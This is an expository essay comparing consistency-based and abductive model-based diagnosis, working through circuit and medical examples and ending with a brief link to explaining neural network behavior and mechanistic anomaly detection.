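# Abductive and consistency-based diagnosis, and what it means for a behavior to be explained

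## Diagnosis from a model: the terms needed

Model-based diagnosis is a branch of artificial intelligence that works out what is wrong with a system (a circuit, an engine, a patient) by reasoning from a description of how the system works. This description, called the *model*, is a set of statements about how the system's parts connect and how each part behaves. A diagnostician, human or program, compares the model's predictions with what the system actually does. If they disagree, the diagnostician looks for an account of the parts that removes the disagreement. Early work in the 1970s dealt with electronic circuits and medicine, and in the 1980s researchers restated it in formal logic. This led to two standards for accepting an account. *Consistency-based diagnosis* accepts an account if it does not contradict the observations, while *abductive diagnosis* also requires the observations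 to follow from it.

Plenty of diagnostic programs have no model in this sense. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, distinguishes diagnosis based on a system's design and observed behavior from what he calls the experiential approach, which relies on rules of thumb, such as that a certain part has failed in 90% of cases where a certain symptom appears. His example of the latter is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that dealt with blood infections and meningitis. A rule of thumb can be very useful even if it doesn't explain why the symptom appears. The two standards matter once there is a model that can yield predictions.

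### A lamp that stays dark

A model of a desk lamp might contain a single statement: if the plug is good, the bulb is good and the switch is on, the lamp shines. If the switch is on, and we assume that the plug and the bulb are good, then the lamp must shine. Logicians call this relation *entailment*. A set of statements entails another statement if that statement is true whenever all the statements in the set are true. Entailment allows no exceptions, so if the model's statement were only that such lamps usually shine under these conditions, it would not follow that this lamp shines.

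But the lamp is dark. A set of statements is *consistent* if all of them could be true together, and the model, the switch position, the two assumptions and the darkness cannot all be true. We can see the darkness and the position of the switch, so it is natural to give up one of the assumptions. Perhaps the bulb is not good. Without the assumption that it is, the remaining statements are consistent again.

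"The bulb is good" was a *defeasible assumption*, one that a person reasons from until there is evidence against it. In ordinary deduction, a new premise never invalidates a conclusion already drawn. In the lamp example it does, since nobody who sees the dark lamp still concludes that all its parts are good. Reasoning in which a new premise can invalidate an earlier conclusion is *nonmonotonic*, and Reiter proved that diagnosis in his sense is an instance of it. He translated diagnostic problems into default logic, a formal system whose rules allow a conclusion as long as nothing contradicts it. Each part has a rule saying that it works normally, and each diagnosis corresponds to one way of applying as many of these rules as possible without contradiction.

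The assumption "the bulb is not good" is consistent with the lamp being dark but does not entail it. The one-statement model contains nothing about how bad bulbs behave, so the same assumption is also consistent with a lamp shining at full strength or flashing green. To entail the darkness, the model needs another statement, for instance that a burnt-out bulb gives no light. "The bulb is burnt out" then entails that the lamp is dark, and the observation is *covered*, meaning that it follows from the model, the circumstances and the assumptions made.

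Lucas (1997), in *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation*, uses an electrical device that runs badly to show how little the weaker standard can require. If the model includes the plug, and we assume the plug is out of the socket, the model no longer predicts normal running. Nothing then contradicts the observed misbehavior, so the plug becomes a diagnosis, which is absurd because the device was running. Lucas calls the approach "rather crude" and reports that Konolige calls such diagnoses excuses. The fault lies partly in the model, though. If the model also states that an unplugged device does not run at all, the plug diagnosis contradicts the observation and the same standard rules it out. The example is therefore evidence against using consistency with an incomplete model more than against consistency itself.

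In an intermediate case, the model describes the fault incompletely. In *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*, Theseider Dupré treats a prediction as a set of possible values. A prediction is consistent with an observation if some predicted value lies within what was observed, and implies it if every predicted value does. If a loose plug leaves a lamp either dim or dark, and the lamp is dark, then "the plug is loose" is consistent with the observation but does not imply it. Any account that implies the observation is also consistent with it, so for a given model the abductive standard can rule out diagnoses that consistency allows but cannot add any.

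### Components, modes, context and observations

A model used for diagnosis divides the system into *components*, the parts that may be at fault. Reiter requires a finite list of components, fixed in advance, and a diagnosis can include only components on that list. He admits that his theory therefore cannot deal with bridge faults in digital circuits, in which current passes between points that the design keeps apart even though no listed component has failed. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, uses a circuit of two logic gates in which the gates can fail but the wires cannot, and describes this as a modeling choice. Under that assumption, a broken wire can only show up as a fault in a gate.

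Each component is in some *behavioral mode*, one of the ways it can behave. The simplest models have two modes, normal and abnormal, and describe only the normal one. For example, a normal AND gate in a circuit outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. A two-mode model includes that rule but doesn't specify what an abnormal gate does. Later models have several fault modes, each with its own rule. In Theseider Dupré's example, the gate may be "stuck at 0", which means it outputs 0 whatever its inputs are. A complete account of the system then assigns one mode to every component. Fault modes also appear to some extent in the earlier theory, where Reiter shows how to state that a faulty resistor is normally either open or shorted.

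In *Normality and Faults in Logic-Based Diagnosis*, Poole points out that "normal" can mean that a component always works correctly, or that it gives the correct output in the case at hand. He imagines two inverters in series, each turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A 1 goes in and, as expected, a 1 comes out. If "normal" means always correct, this observation doesn't rule out a fault in either inverter, because either might still fail on the next input. If it means correct in this case, the observation rules out exactly one inverter being abnormal, because a single wrong output would have made the final result 0. De Kleer and Williams, whose work on circuits is discussed below, use the "always" sense and allow that a faulty component may work correctly on the inputs it receives. Abductive diagnosis needs the narrower sense, because calling an inverter abnormal in general does not imply that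 it failed in this case, and so does not imply the measured output.

The remaining distinction is between context and observations. The *context* is the set of inputs and conditions that a diagnosis may take as given; an *observation* is a measured value that it has to account for, or at least not contradict. Poole shows why the distinction matters with a device that has a port at each end. Someone puts a 4 into the left port and a 16 appears at the right. One could record this as "there was a 4 on the left and a 16 on the right" or as "if there is a 4 on the left, there is a 16 on the right". The argument for the conditional version is that the experimenter supplied the 4 rather than observing it.

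The distinction between inputs and outputs makes little difference to the consistency standard, which requires only that all the statements be consistent together. Reiter lists a circuit's inputs and outputs as one observation, and remarks that separate inputs and outputs are a feature of digital circuits and many man-made devices rather than of his general theory. The abductive standard needs the distinction, because no assumption about the inside of the device implies that an experimenter would choose the number 4. If the 4 counted as something to explain, no diagnosis would ever succeed. Poole's simplest remedy is to treat the input as a fact under both standards. Context also matters in medicine. As Lucas notes, many causal relations between a disease and its signs depend on the patient's age, which the physician uses without expecting the disease to explain it.

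### Circuits and clinics

The consistency standard grew out of troubleshooting. In the 1970s Johan de Kleer worked on programs that located faults in electronic circuits, and in the early 1980s Michael Genesereth wrote circuit descriptions in logic and used a theorem prover to find the components that might be faulty. In 1987 two papers in *Artificial Intelligence* extended this work to several simultaneous faults. Reiter's paper supplied the logical theory, and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a working program, the General Diagnostic Engine.

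De Kleer and Williams's running example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. The first multiplier computes 3 × 2, and the second and third each compute 2 × 3. The first adder sums the first two products and the second sums the last two, so both outputs should be 12. The measured outputs are 10 and 12. A fault in the first multiplier or the first adder would account for the 10. A fault in the second multiplier alone would not explain both measurements, because its product goes to both adders and an error of 2 there would have made both outputs 10. It remains a suspect only together with a second fault, in the third multiplier or the second adder, that brings the second output back to 12. This reasoning doesn't require a description of how multipliers or adders break. De Kleer and Williams present that as an advantage of the approach, since models of how the parts behave when they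 work are enough.

This advantage was especially attractive for circuits because, as Lucas observes, a new device has no history of failures and can be diagnosed only from its design. Physicians have long records of what diseases do, but no blueprint of the healthy body comparable to a circuit diagram. The early medical programs reflect this. CASNET, for glaucoma, and ABEL, for disorders of the body's salts and acidity, represented disease as chains of cause and effect.

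Lucas traces the abductive tradition to this causal reasoning, starting with papers by Harry Pople in 1973 and 1977. In 1983 James Reggia and colleagues gave it a form that needs no formal logic. Their method takes a list of disorders, a list of symptoms and a table of which disorders can cause which symptoms, and looks for the smallest set of disorders that together can cause every observed symptom. The logical versions followed later in the decade. David Poole and colleagues built Theorist, a system in which the user supplies facts and possible hypotheses. An explanation is a set of these hypotheses that is consistent with the facts and, together with them, implies the thing to be explained. Luca Console and Pietro Torasso wrote medical knowledge as rules running from cause to effect (influenza causes fever, fever causes thirst) and required a diagnosis to entail each observed finding through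 these rules.

The two traditions overlapped. Reiter translated the set-covering model of Reggia and colleagues into his own consistency-based theory by adding, for every symptom, a statement that if the symptom is observed, at least one of its listed causes is present. The resulting diagnoses were nearly the same as theirs, except that Reiter kept every group of disorders from which none could be removed without leaving an observed symptom with no cause, whereas Reggia and colleagues kept only the groups with the fewest members. Poole expressed both standards in Theorist. He concluded that they are equally powerful but require different knowledge about the world, and he doubted that one description of a subject could serve both. The consistency-based standard arose from work on circuits and the abductive standard from work on medicine, but the choice between them depends on what the model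 contains and what the diagnosis is for, not on the subject matter.

### From faulty devices to trained networks

Researchers have since used both standards to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems, though Bertossi reports that abduction already has a sizeable literature there and consistency-based diagnosis has had much less attention. His own explanations identify the input features responsible for a classifier's answer, and they can do so without examining its internal workings. Other explanations describe those workings, which changes the purpose of comparing a model with the system. De Kleer and Williams distinguish two ways of assigning blame when the two disagree. A troubleshooter presumes that the model is right and looks for a broken part, whereas a scientist forming a theory presumes that the system is right and corrects the model. Someone trying to explain a neural network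 is closer to the scientist.

A trained neural network is a large calculation containing many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure has tuned on examples. Given an input, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, and then an output. The activations change with the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends. A *mechanistic explanation* accounts for some behavior of the network in terms of its weights, its activations and the distribution of its inputs. For example, the explanation might be that certain weights make one activation large after an opening quotation mark, and that this activation raises the probability of a closing one. Suppose researchers have a mechanistic explanation that accounts for a behavior on a body of trusted data, and the network then behaves the same way on a new input. Mechanistic anomaly detection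 means trying to flag the new input if the behavior arose for a reason other than the usual explanation. Any test for this has to specify whether an explanation accounts for the behavior on the new input when it merely doesn't contradict that behavior, or only when the behavior follows from it.

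## Consistency: the observation is not contradicted

Reiter's theory starts from a contradiction between the model, the observation and the assumption that every component is normal. To remove the contradiction, we must drop that assumption for some components. Dropping it for all of them would work, but would declare the whole system broken. Reiter therefore adds a principle of parsimony, under which a diagnosis conjectures only a minimal set of faulty components, meaning that no smaller set within it would also remove the contradiction.

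In symbols, let SD be the model, OBS the observation, and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. The sign ¬ means "not", and ∪ pools sets of statements. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c not in Δ}

is consistent. It follows that a diagnosis exists whenever the model and the observation do not contradict each other on their own. If the system behaves as the model predicts, the only diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that nothing is faulty. Reiter describes his aim as explaining the inconsistency, which is a different thing from explaining the observation.

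### A full adder with two wrong outputs

His main example, which he took from Genesereth, is a full adder. This circuit adds two binary digits and a carry from the previous column, and outputs a sum digit and a new carry. Its five gates are two exclusive-or gates (X1 and X2), two AND gates (A1 and A2) and an OR gate (R1). An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. X1 and A1 both receive the two digits. X2 and A2 both receive X1's output and the incoming carry. X2 outputs the sum, and R1 combines the outputs of A1 and A2 into the new carry.

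Suppose the digits are 1 and 0 and the incoming carry is 1. A normal X1 outputs 1, so X2 receives two 1s and outputs 0. A1 outputs 0 and A2 outputs 1, so R1 outputs 1. The model predicts sum 0 and carry 1, which is correct, since 1 + 0 + 1 is 2, or 10 in binary. The physical adder outputs sum 1 and carry 0, both wrong.

Reiter finds the diagnoses from *conflict sets*, an idea he took from de Kleer. A conflict set is a set of components that, given the observation, cannot all be normal. The wrong sum yields the conflict set {X1, X2}, because if both gates were normal the sum would be 0. The wrong carry yields {X1, A2, R1}. If X1 and A2 are normal, the OR gate R1 receives a 1, and if R1 is also normal, it outputs 1 whatever its other input is. A1 supplies that other input, so it is not in the set.

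A diagnosis must include at least one member of every conflict set, because otherwise that whole set would still count as normal. X1 belongs to both conflict sets, so {X1} is a diagnosis. A diagnosis without X1 needs X2 from the first set and either A2 or R1 from the second, which gives {X2, A2} and {X2, R1}. The pair {X1, X2} also includes a member of each conflict set, but it is not minimal because X1 alone is enough. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that include a member of every conflict set. His algorithm builds them up one component at a time and calls a theorem prover only when it needs another conflict set. Five calls are enough for the adder, whereas testing every set of gates would mean testing 32 sets.

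Components normally fail independently, so Reiter considers {X1} the most likely of the three diagnoses. He still objects to keeping only the diagnoses with the fewest faulty components, because that would discard the two double faults, which he finds plausible.

### What "X1 is abnormal" implies

The model describes each gate's behavior only when the gate is normal. If X1 is abnormal and the other four gates are normal, X1's output may be 0 or 1. If it is 0, X2 receives 0 and 1, so the sum is 1, and both AND gates output 0, so the carry is 0, as observed. If it is 1, the sum is 0 and the carry is 1, as in a healthy adder. The diagnosis {X1} therefore permits the observed outputs but does not imply them. The sum and carry differ in both cases, so {X1} would not be a diagnosis if the adder had output two 1s.

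The double faults imply even less. If X2 and A2 are both abnormal, nothing constrains the sum, and the carry equals whatever A2 outputs, so all four combinations of outputs are possible. The same is true if X2 and R1 are both abnormal.

The entailment runs from the observation to the diagnosis. The observation and the assumption that X2, A1, A2 and R1 are normal imply that X1 is abnormal. Reiter proves that, for every diagnosis in his sense, the model, the observation and the normality of the remaining components together imply that each component in the diagnosis is faulty. If they did not, one could remove some component from the diagnosis without bringing the contradiction back, so the set would not be minimal.

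Reiter does say that a diagnosis "predicts" things, but he counts the observation among the premises. In his sense, {X1} predicts that X1's output is 0, but only once the sum or the carry has been measured. From the inputs alone, {X1} implies neither the sum nor the carry.

*Analysis of notions of diagnosis* (Lucas, 1998) describes a smaller circuit under the assumption that a defective gate always outputs the opposite of the correct value. If this rule were added to the description of the full adder, an abnormal X1 would output 0, and sum 1 and carry 0 would follow.

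### Dropping minimality

*Characterizing Diagnoses and Systems* (de Kleer, Mackworth and Reiter, 1990) later redefined a diagnosis as any assignment of "normal" or "abnormal" to every component that is consistent with the model and the observation. It uses the term *minimal diagnosis* for what Reiter had called a diagnosis. Of the 32 possible assignments for the faulty adder, 22 are diagnoses in the new sense.

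When the model doesn't describe how broken components behave, the minimal diagnoses determine all the others, because declaring one more component broken cannot create a contradiction. For example, we can recover all 22 of the adder's diagnoses from its three minimal ones by adding faulty gates. Once the model describes faults, declaring another component broken may create a contradiction, so the minimal diagnoses may no longer determine the rest.

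The paper shows this with two inverters in series. The input is 0, so two working inverters would produce a 0, but the measured output is 1. If the model describes only how working inverters behave, the fault may lie in the first, in the second or in both. Now suppose a broken inverter can fail in only two ways: its output is stuck at 0, or a short circuit passes its input straight through. If the second inverter is broken and its output is 1, it isn't stuck at 0, so it must be passing on a 1 from the first. But a broken first inverter with input 0 outputs 0 in either failure mode. So the inverters cannot both be broken, although either one can be broken alone. The minimal diagnoses are the same as before, but the full set of diagnoses can no longer be reconstructed from them.

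The problem also arises, in a different way, in Olivier Raiman's diagnostic system TRIAL. TRIAL uses the narrower sense of "abnormal" that Poole distinguished, in which if two inverters together give the right output, either both are abnormal or neither is. The minimal diagnosis is then that nothing is wrong. Adding one fault to this diagnosis gives a contradiction, but adding both does not.

The same thing happens in the adder if broken gates always output the opposite of the correct value. The three minimal diagnoses remain, but only 8 of the 32 assignments are still consistent. For instance, X1 and X2 can no longer both be broken, because the two errors would cancel and the sum would be 0.

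De Kleer and colleagues propose *kernel diagnoses* as a new shorthand. A kernel diagnosis declares some components abnormal and others normal and leaves the rest open. Any way of filling in the rest gives a diagnosis, and this would no longer hold if any of the declarations were dropped. For the original adder, the three kernel diagnoses match the three minimal ones. For the inverters with known failure modes, the kernel diagnoses are "the first is abnormal and the second normal" and the reverse. A list of kernel diagnoses can be longer than the list of minimal ones. The circuit of multipliers and adders that de Kleer and Williams used has four minimal diagnoses, but if "abnormal" means "wrong in this case", it has six kernel diagnoses.

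Consistency alone rules out very little. If the adder had given the correct outputs, all 32 assignments would have been diagnoses under the original model, including the one in which every gate is broken, since that model allows a broken gate to give the right answer by chance. Reiter's definition gave the verdict "nothing is wrong" because it also required minimality. Lucas comments that minimality is "merely a measure of plausibility" and that other measures may serve as well. De Kleer and Williams, for example, rank diagnoses by probability. It seems right to me to use consistency to determine which diagnoses are possible and a separate judgment to decide which of them to believe.

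### Excuses

Randall Davis's 1984 troubleshooting program used a simple mechanical counterpart of Reiter's definition. It switched off the rule for a suspected component and checked whether the contradiction disappeared. Lucas's unplugged device passes this test because, once the rule for the plug is off, the model makes no prediction that the device's misbehavior could contradict. Konolige's word "excuses" reflects the fact that, as Lucas puts it, there may be no way to explain them in terms of cause and effect.

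The objection also applies to the adder, but not equally to all its diagnoses. {X1} replaces the false prediction with a weaker one, that sum and carry differ, which the adder could have violated. {X2, A2} removes the prediction without replacing it, so for this input it would have been consistent with any outputs. In that respect it is no better than blaming the plug, but it does at least compete with other diagnoses, and measurements inside the circuit can count against it.

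The usual reply is that when nobody knows how the components fail, as with new devices, a diagnosis can only be expected to locate the fault. Lucas adds that even when knowledge of faults exists, writing it all down may be too cumbersome. An incomplete list of faults doesn't help much either. De Kleer and colleagues point out that if a component may also fail in some unknown way, one can't infer anything useful from its being abnormal without adding probabilities.

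Knowing which part may be faulty is often enough for a repair. *Consistency-Based Diagnosis*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, gives the example of a house in which three switches are up and two lights are dark. The wiring model yields two conflict sets, and one circuit breaker belongs to both. Either that breaker is faulty, or there are at least two faults among the switches and lights, in one of six combinations. The householder can check the breaker first without knowing how breakers fail. Consistency is therefore useful for finding parts to test or replace, but "X1 is abnormal" does not explain why the adder's sum was 1 rather than 0.

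### Diagnoses that a further reading cancels

A diagnosis in this sense is also provisional. Suppose a technician knows the adder's inputs and reads the other values one at a time. The table shows the minimal diagnoses after each reading and the number of assignments still consistent under the original model, which describes only normal gates.

| Readings so far | Minimal diagnoses | Consistent assignments (of 32) |
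|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | No fault | 32 |
| Sum is 1 | {X1}, {X2} | 24 |
| Carry is 0 as well | {X1}, {X2, A2}, {X2, R1} | 22 |
| X1's output is 1 as well | {X2, A2}, {X2, R1} | 12 |

After the first reading, a fault in X2 alone is a valid diagnosis. The carry reading rules it out, because the carry would have been 1 if X1, A2 and R1 were normal. Finding that X1 outputs 1 then rules out {X1}, because a fault in X1 alone could have produced the two wrong outputs only if X1 had output 0. The reasoning is nonmonotonic because each diagnosis depends on the absence of a contradiction, and a new observation can introduce one.

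The model and the first reading imply that X1 and X2 cannot both be normal, and no later reading changes that. Later readings can only reduce the number of consistent assignments. New minimal diagnoses appear when the smaller diagnoses they contain are ruled out. For example, {X2, A2} was already consistent after the first reading, but it wasn't minimal because {X2} was also consistent.

Reiter gives a more drastic case with the circuit of multipliers and adders, whose outputs should both have been 12 but were 10 and 12. If only the first multiplier or the first adder is faulty, the second multiplier's output must be 6. Under either of the two double-fault diagnoses, it must be 4. If a technician measures it and finds 5, the measurement contradicts all four diagnoses. Four new ones replace them, each with three faulty components: the second multiplier, either the first multiplier or the first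 adder, and either the third multiplier or the second adder.

This complicates the search for a fault, because a technician cannot list the diagnoses at the start and cross them off. Reiter shows that crossing off works for single faults, provided that earlier observations have ruled out "no fault" and that every current diagnosis determines whether the reading will have a given value. Any new diagnosis then involves several components. In the same circuit, a reading of 6 at the first multiplier leaves the first adder as the only single-fault diagnosis. A reading of 5 at the second multiplier leaves none, so more than one component must be faulty.

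## Abduction: the observation must follow

In the faulty full adder, assuming that X1 is abnormal allowed two pairs of outputs, including the measured pair. This assumption is too weak for an abductive diagnosis, whose assumptions must imply the measured values when added to the model.

Poole (1989), in *Explanation and Prediction*, puts the definition behind his system Theorist into symbols. Let F be the facts and H the possible hypotheses that the user supplies. A *scenario* is any set D of hypotheses from H that is consistent with F. With ⊨ for "entails", a scenario is an *explanation* of an observation g if

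F ∪ D ⊨ g.

Nothing outside H can go into D, so the user decides in advance what may count as an explanation.

Poole gives a medical example in *Representing Knowledge for Logic-based Diagnosis*. The facts are that tennis elbow makes the elbow ache, that dishpan hands (skin irritated by washing up) make the hands ache, and that arthritis makes both ache. The possible hypotheses are the three ailments. If a patient's elbow aches, either tennis elbow or arthritis explains it. If the hands ache as well, arthritis still explains both aches, and so does tennis elbow together with dishpan hands. Tennis elbow alone is no longer an explanation because it doesn't imply that the hands ache, even though nothing contradicts it. Under the abductive standard, a new observation rules out any diagnosis that doesn't imply it, whereas under the consistency standard it rules out only the diagnoses it contradicts.

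A scenario must be consistent, so a contradiction still rules it out. In Poole's example of a polluted stream, if sulphuric acid would leave sulphates in the water, and it is a fact that the samples contain none, then no scenario can include sulphuric acid. If the samples had contained sulphates, the acid could have explained them by the same rule from cause to effect.

### Causes that may fail to produce their effects

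Poole's definition applies to any set of facts. *A Theory of Diagnosis for Incomplete Causal Models* (Console, Theseider Dupré and Torasso, 1989) developed a theory specifically for rules that run from causes to effects. In Lucas's presentation, a solution is a set of assumptions that meets two conditions. The *covering condition* requires the causal model and the assumptions together to imply every observed finding. The *consistency condition* requires the model and the assumptions not to contradict the absence of the findings that count as absent.

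The difficulty is that many diseases produce a given symptom in some patients and not in others, whereas an implication has no exceptions. Console and colleagues therefore add an extra premise to the rule, called an *assumption literal*. With → for "implies" and ∧ for "and", the rule for influenza and muscle pain becomes

influenza ∧ α → muscle pain.

The literal α stands for whatever else has to be true for influenza to cause muscle pain in this patient, without specifying what that is. Influenza now implies muscle pain only in conjunction with α.

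Lucas works through a small model with two such rules. Influenza always causes fever, fever always causes thirst, and sport always causes muscle pain. Fever may cause chills, and influenza may cause muscle pain. The patient is thirsty and has muscle pain but no chills. If a solution may contain only root causes and assumption literals, every solution must include influenza, because no other root cause leads to thirst. The muscle pain can come from influenza with its literal α, from sport, or from both, so there are three solutions. The consistency condition excludes the literal that links fever to chills from all three, because the model would then predict chills.

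Lucas then follows Console and colleagues in taking only the disorders in a solution as the diagnosis, so the solution "influenza and α" becomes the diagnosis "influenza". This is a natural thing to tell a patient, but influenza alone does not imply the muscle pain. The diagnosis meets the abductive standard only when combined with the omitted assumption α.

### A cough and a fever

*A New Inference Method for Frame-Based Expert Systems* (Reggia, Nau and Wang, 1983) introduced the set-covering method, which uses a table of the possible effects of each disorder. A set of disorders is a *cover* if the table lists every observed finding as a possible effect of at least one disorder in the set.

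In an example from Lucas, influenza causes cough, fever and sneezing; a cold causes cough and sneezing; and pneumonia causes fever and dyspnoea (shortness of breath). A patient has a cough and a fever. A cold alone does not cover the fever, and pneumonia alone does not cover the cough, but the two together cover both symptoms. So does influenza, alone or with either or both of the other illnesses. That makes five covers by Lucas's definition, but he lists only four, omitting influenza with pneumonia.

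Two of the five, influenza alone and a cold with pneumonia, are *irredundant*, meaning that removing any disorder would leave a finding uncovered. The smallest cover is influenza alone.

An illness need not produce all its effects for this account to apply. In Peng and Reggia (1986), *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses*, a link in the table means only that the disorder "may cause" the finding. Lucas shows how to translate such a table into the causal theory by giving every link its own assumption literal. The covers are then exactly the abductive diagnoses. To explain the cough and the fever by influenza, for example, we assume the literals for those two effects and leave out the one for sneezing.

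Suppose instead that each illness always produces all its effects. Suppose also that the doctor has found the patient's breathing normal but doesn't know whether the patient has been sneezing. These assumptions affect the five covers differently.

| Illnesses assumed | Findings implied | Covers cough and fever | Covers them and is consistent with normal breathing | Implies exactly cough and fever |
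|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Cough, fever, sneezing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenza, cold | Cough, fever, sneezing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenza, pneumonia | Cough, fever, sneezing, dyspnoea | Yes | No | No |
| Cold, pneumonia | Cough, fever, sneezing, dyspnoea | Yes | No | No |
| All three | Cough, fever, sneezing, dyspnoea | Yes | No | No |

The last column shows the requirement that Lucas attributes to Tom Bylander and colleagues, who define a diagnosis as a set of disorders whose predicted findings equal the observed ones. Under this definition, a patient with a cough and fever but no recorded sneezing has no diagnosis here, because both illnesses that cause a cough also cause sneezing. Lucas calls the requirement "very restrictive". Bylander and colleagues do allow a combination of disorders to have effects that differ from the combined effects of its members, so a model in which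 one illness suppressed another's symptoms might still produce a match. This table of effects has no such interactions.

The consistency condition can also require an exact match, depending on which findings count as absent. Lucas describes two versions of the condition and shows the difference with a patient who has a fever and low blood oxygen. In his model, influenza always causes fever and cough, and a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) always causes low blood oxygen. Nobody has recorded a cough. In one version, every finding not on record counts as absent. Influenza is then ruled out because it would imply a cough, nothing else covers the fever, and the patient has no diagnosis. In the other version, a finding counts as absent only if the relevant test gave a different result. Nobody asked about symptoms, so the cough is unknown, and influenza with an embolism is a diagnosis.

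If every unrecorded finding counts as absent and the rules have no assumption literals, covering and consistency together amount to exact matching, since a solution must imply all the recorded findings and no others. Exact matching is reasonable only when the record is complete. The second version avoids this problem but leaves a prediction untested. If the doctor later asks about a cough and the patient has none, that counts against influenza, and Lucas reports that Console and Torasso give no specific advice for that situation.

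### The price of an assumption literal

Assumption literals make the model more realistic, but they also make the covering condition much easier to meet. The literal α in the influenza rule has only one consequence, that influenza, if present, causes muscle pain, so nothing else in the model can count for or against it. If every link has such a literal, a disease that can cause a finding can always cover it. The absence of another effect also never rules the disease out, because we can decline to assume the literal for that effect. In the illness example, normal breathing would no longer exclude pneumonia.

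The observation still follows from the solution, so the formal requirement is met. But the derivation now relies partly on an assumption whose only support is the observation we wanted to explain. For the muscle pain, "influenza and α" means little more than that the patient has influenza and that it caused the pain.

Theorist allows the same approach. Poole suggests that when a cause doesn't always produce a symptom, the user should list "this cause implies this symptom" as a possible hypothesis rather than a fact. The hypothesis can then help explain the symptom when it appears, but the symptom's absence doesn't rule out the cause.

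In *Explanation and Prediction*, Poole also uses some such hypotheses for prediction. He divides hypotheses into *conjectures*, which are possibly true and serve only to explain, and *defaults*, which are typically true and may also serve to predict. Two conjectures are that a patient has a broken leg and that the patient has a brain tumour. Two defaults are that broken legs are typically bent and that they are typically sore. If the leg is bent, Theorist explains this by a broken leg and the first default. It then uses the second default to predict that the leg is sore, but it does not predict a headache, which a tumour would typically cause. The doctor can check whether the leg is sore, but finding that it is not would not refute the diagnosis, since typical effects can fail to appear.

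Peng and Reggia quantify these assumptions by giving each link a *causal strength*, the probability that the disorder, when present, causes the finding. They assume that disorders occur independently of each other, that a link's strength doesn't depend on which other disorders are present, and that every finding is caused by some disorder. The relative likelihood of a set of disorders is then the product of three factors: the probability that the disorders would cause all the observed findings, the probability that they would cause none of the absent ones, and the product of the disorders' prior odds, which reflect how common each disorder is.

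In their numerical example, a patient has two findings. A rare disorder, present in 1% of people, causes one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.1. It also causes a third finding, absent in this patient, with probability 0.8. Its relative likelihood is about 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.00004. The alternative is a pair of common disorders, present in 10% and 20% of people, each of which causes one of the patient's two findings with probability 0.9. Either can also cause a fourth finding, which is absent too. The pair's relative likelihood is 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.028, or about 0.013, roughly 300 times as high.

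Both hypotheses cover the findings, so the covering condition cannot distinguish them. Their probabilities differ, however, because weak links and missing effects now count against the rare disorder. Covering still matters in this calculation because, if every finding is assumed to have a cause in the table, a set of disorders that leaves an observed finding uncovered has likelihood zero.

### Observations that explain themselves

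Every statement implies itself, so a definition of explanation based on implication needs some way to stop an observation from explaining itself. Consistency-based diagnosis includes the observations among the facts to find out what they contradict. If we did this when looking for an explanation, the facts alone would imply the observations, and the empty set of hypotheses would explain every observation. Poole therefore leaves the observations out of the facts in his definition of abductive diagnosis.

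The list of hypotheses also needs care. If it included "the elbow aches", that would explain the aching elbow. Intermediate states are harder to judge. In the model with influenza and sport, influenza causes fever, and fever causes thirst. If we may assume a fever directly, then fever and sport explain the patient's thirst and muscle pain, but nothing explains the fever. Console and colleagues avoid this by allowing a solution to assume only *initial* causes, those that are not the effect of anything else in the model. Lucas describes a multi-layered version of set covering that deliberately makes an exception by letting a user enter a disorder as if it were a finding, which the system then treats as already established. This seems sensible if a physician has confirmed the disorder by other means and now wants to know what it explains.

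The rules can also let an observation be part of its own explanation. Finin and Morris (1989), in *Abductive reasoning in multiple fault diagnosis*, point out that "X and Y" always implies X. If any valid implication could serve as a rule, we could explain any observation O by "2 + 2 = 4, and O". In their more realistic example, a mechanic may know that if an engine knocks, its timing is bad. This rule is useful for finding the fault, but used abductively it would make the knocking an explanation of the bad timing, when in fact the bad timing causes the knocking.

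Finin and Morris conclude that the rules must express causal relationships. Theorist's fixed list of hypotheses blocks the arithmetic example, since nobody would put that conjunction on the list, but it would not block the other example if the user had listed knocking as a hypothesis. Poole offers no theory of causality. He leaves it to whoever builds the model to decide what counts as a cause, and the entailment test cannot check that decision.

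Assumption literals nearly have the same problem. If the rule were "α implies muscle pain", with no disease in it, α would be another name for the observation. Because the actual rule also requires influenza, we have to assume a disease that has other effects we can check, such as fever.

### Too many assumptions

If a set of assumptions implies an observation, any larger set also implies it, as long as the larger set is consistent. The covering condition therefore never gives a reason to leave a disorder out, so every abductive theory needs a separate rule of parsimony, as Reiter's consistency-based theory did.

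Peng and Reggia compare several such rules. The strictest accepts only single disorders, so it is unsuitable when a patient may have two. *Minimality*, in their terminology, keeps the covers with the fewest disorders. *Irredundancy* corresponds to Reiter's minimality. *Relevance* requires only that each disorder could cause at least one observed finding. In the illness example all five covers are relevant, so this rule removes nothing. If the patient had only a cough, it would remove any set that included pneumonia.

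Finin and Morris apply set covering to a car that uses too much fuel, stalls when cold and has no headlights. A bad choke or a bad carburettor chip could cause both the fuel consumption and the stalling. Otherwise, a bad temperature sensor causes the stalling, and one of four other faults causes the fuel consumption. Either a bad fuse or a short circuit explains the headlights. This gives twelve irredundant covers, four with two faults and eight with three, so a rule that prefers the fewest faults discards eight of the twelve before anyone inspects the car.

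Such a rule can discard the right answer. In Peng and Reggia's numerical example, the smallest cover is the rare disorder, but the pair of common disorders is far more likely. Poole makes the same objection to counting, and adds that small changes in how the problem is written may change the count. Peng and Reggia find that the smallest covers are likely to include the most probable one if all disorders are about equally rare and the causal links are mostly strong. Irredundancy is safer because it keeps both the rare disorder and the common pair.

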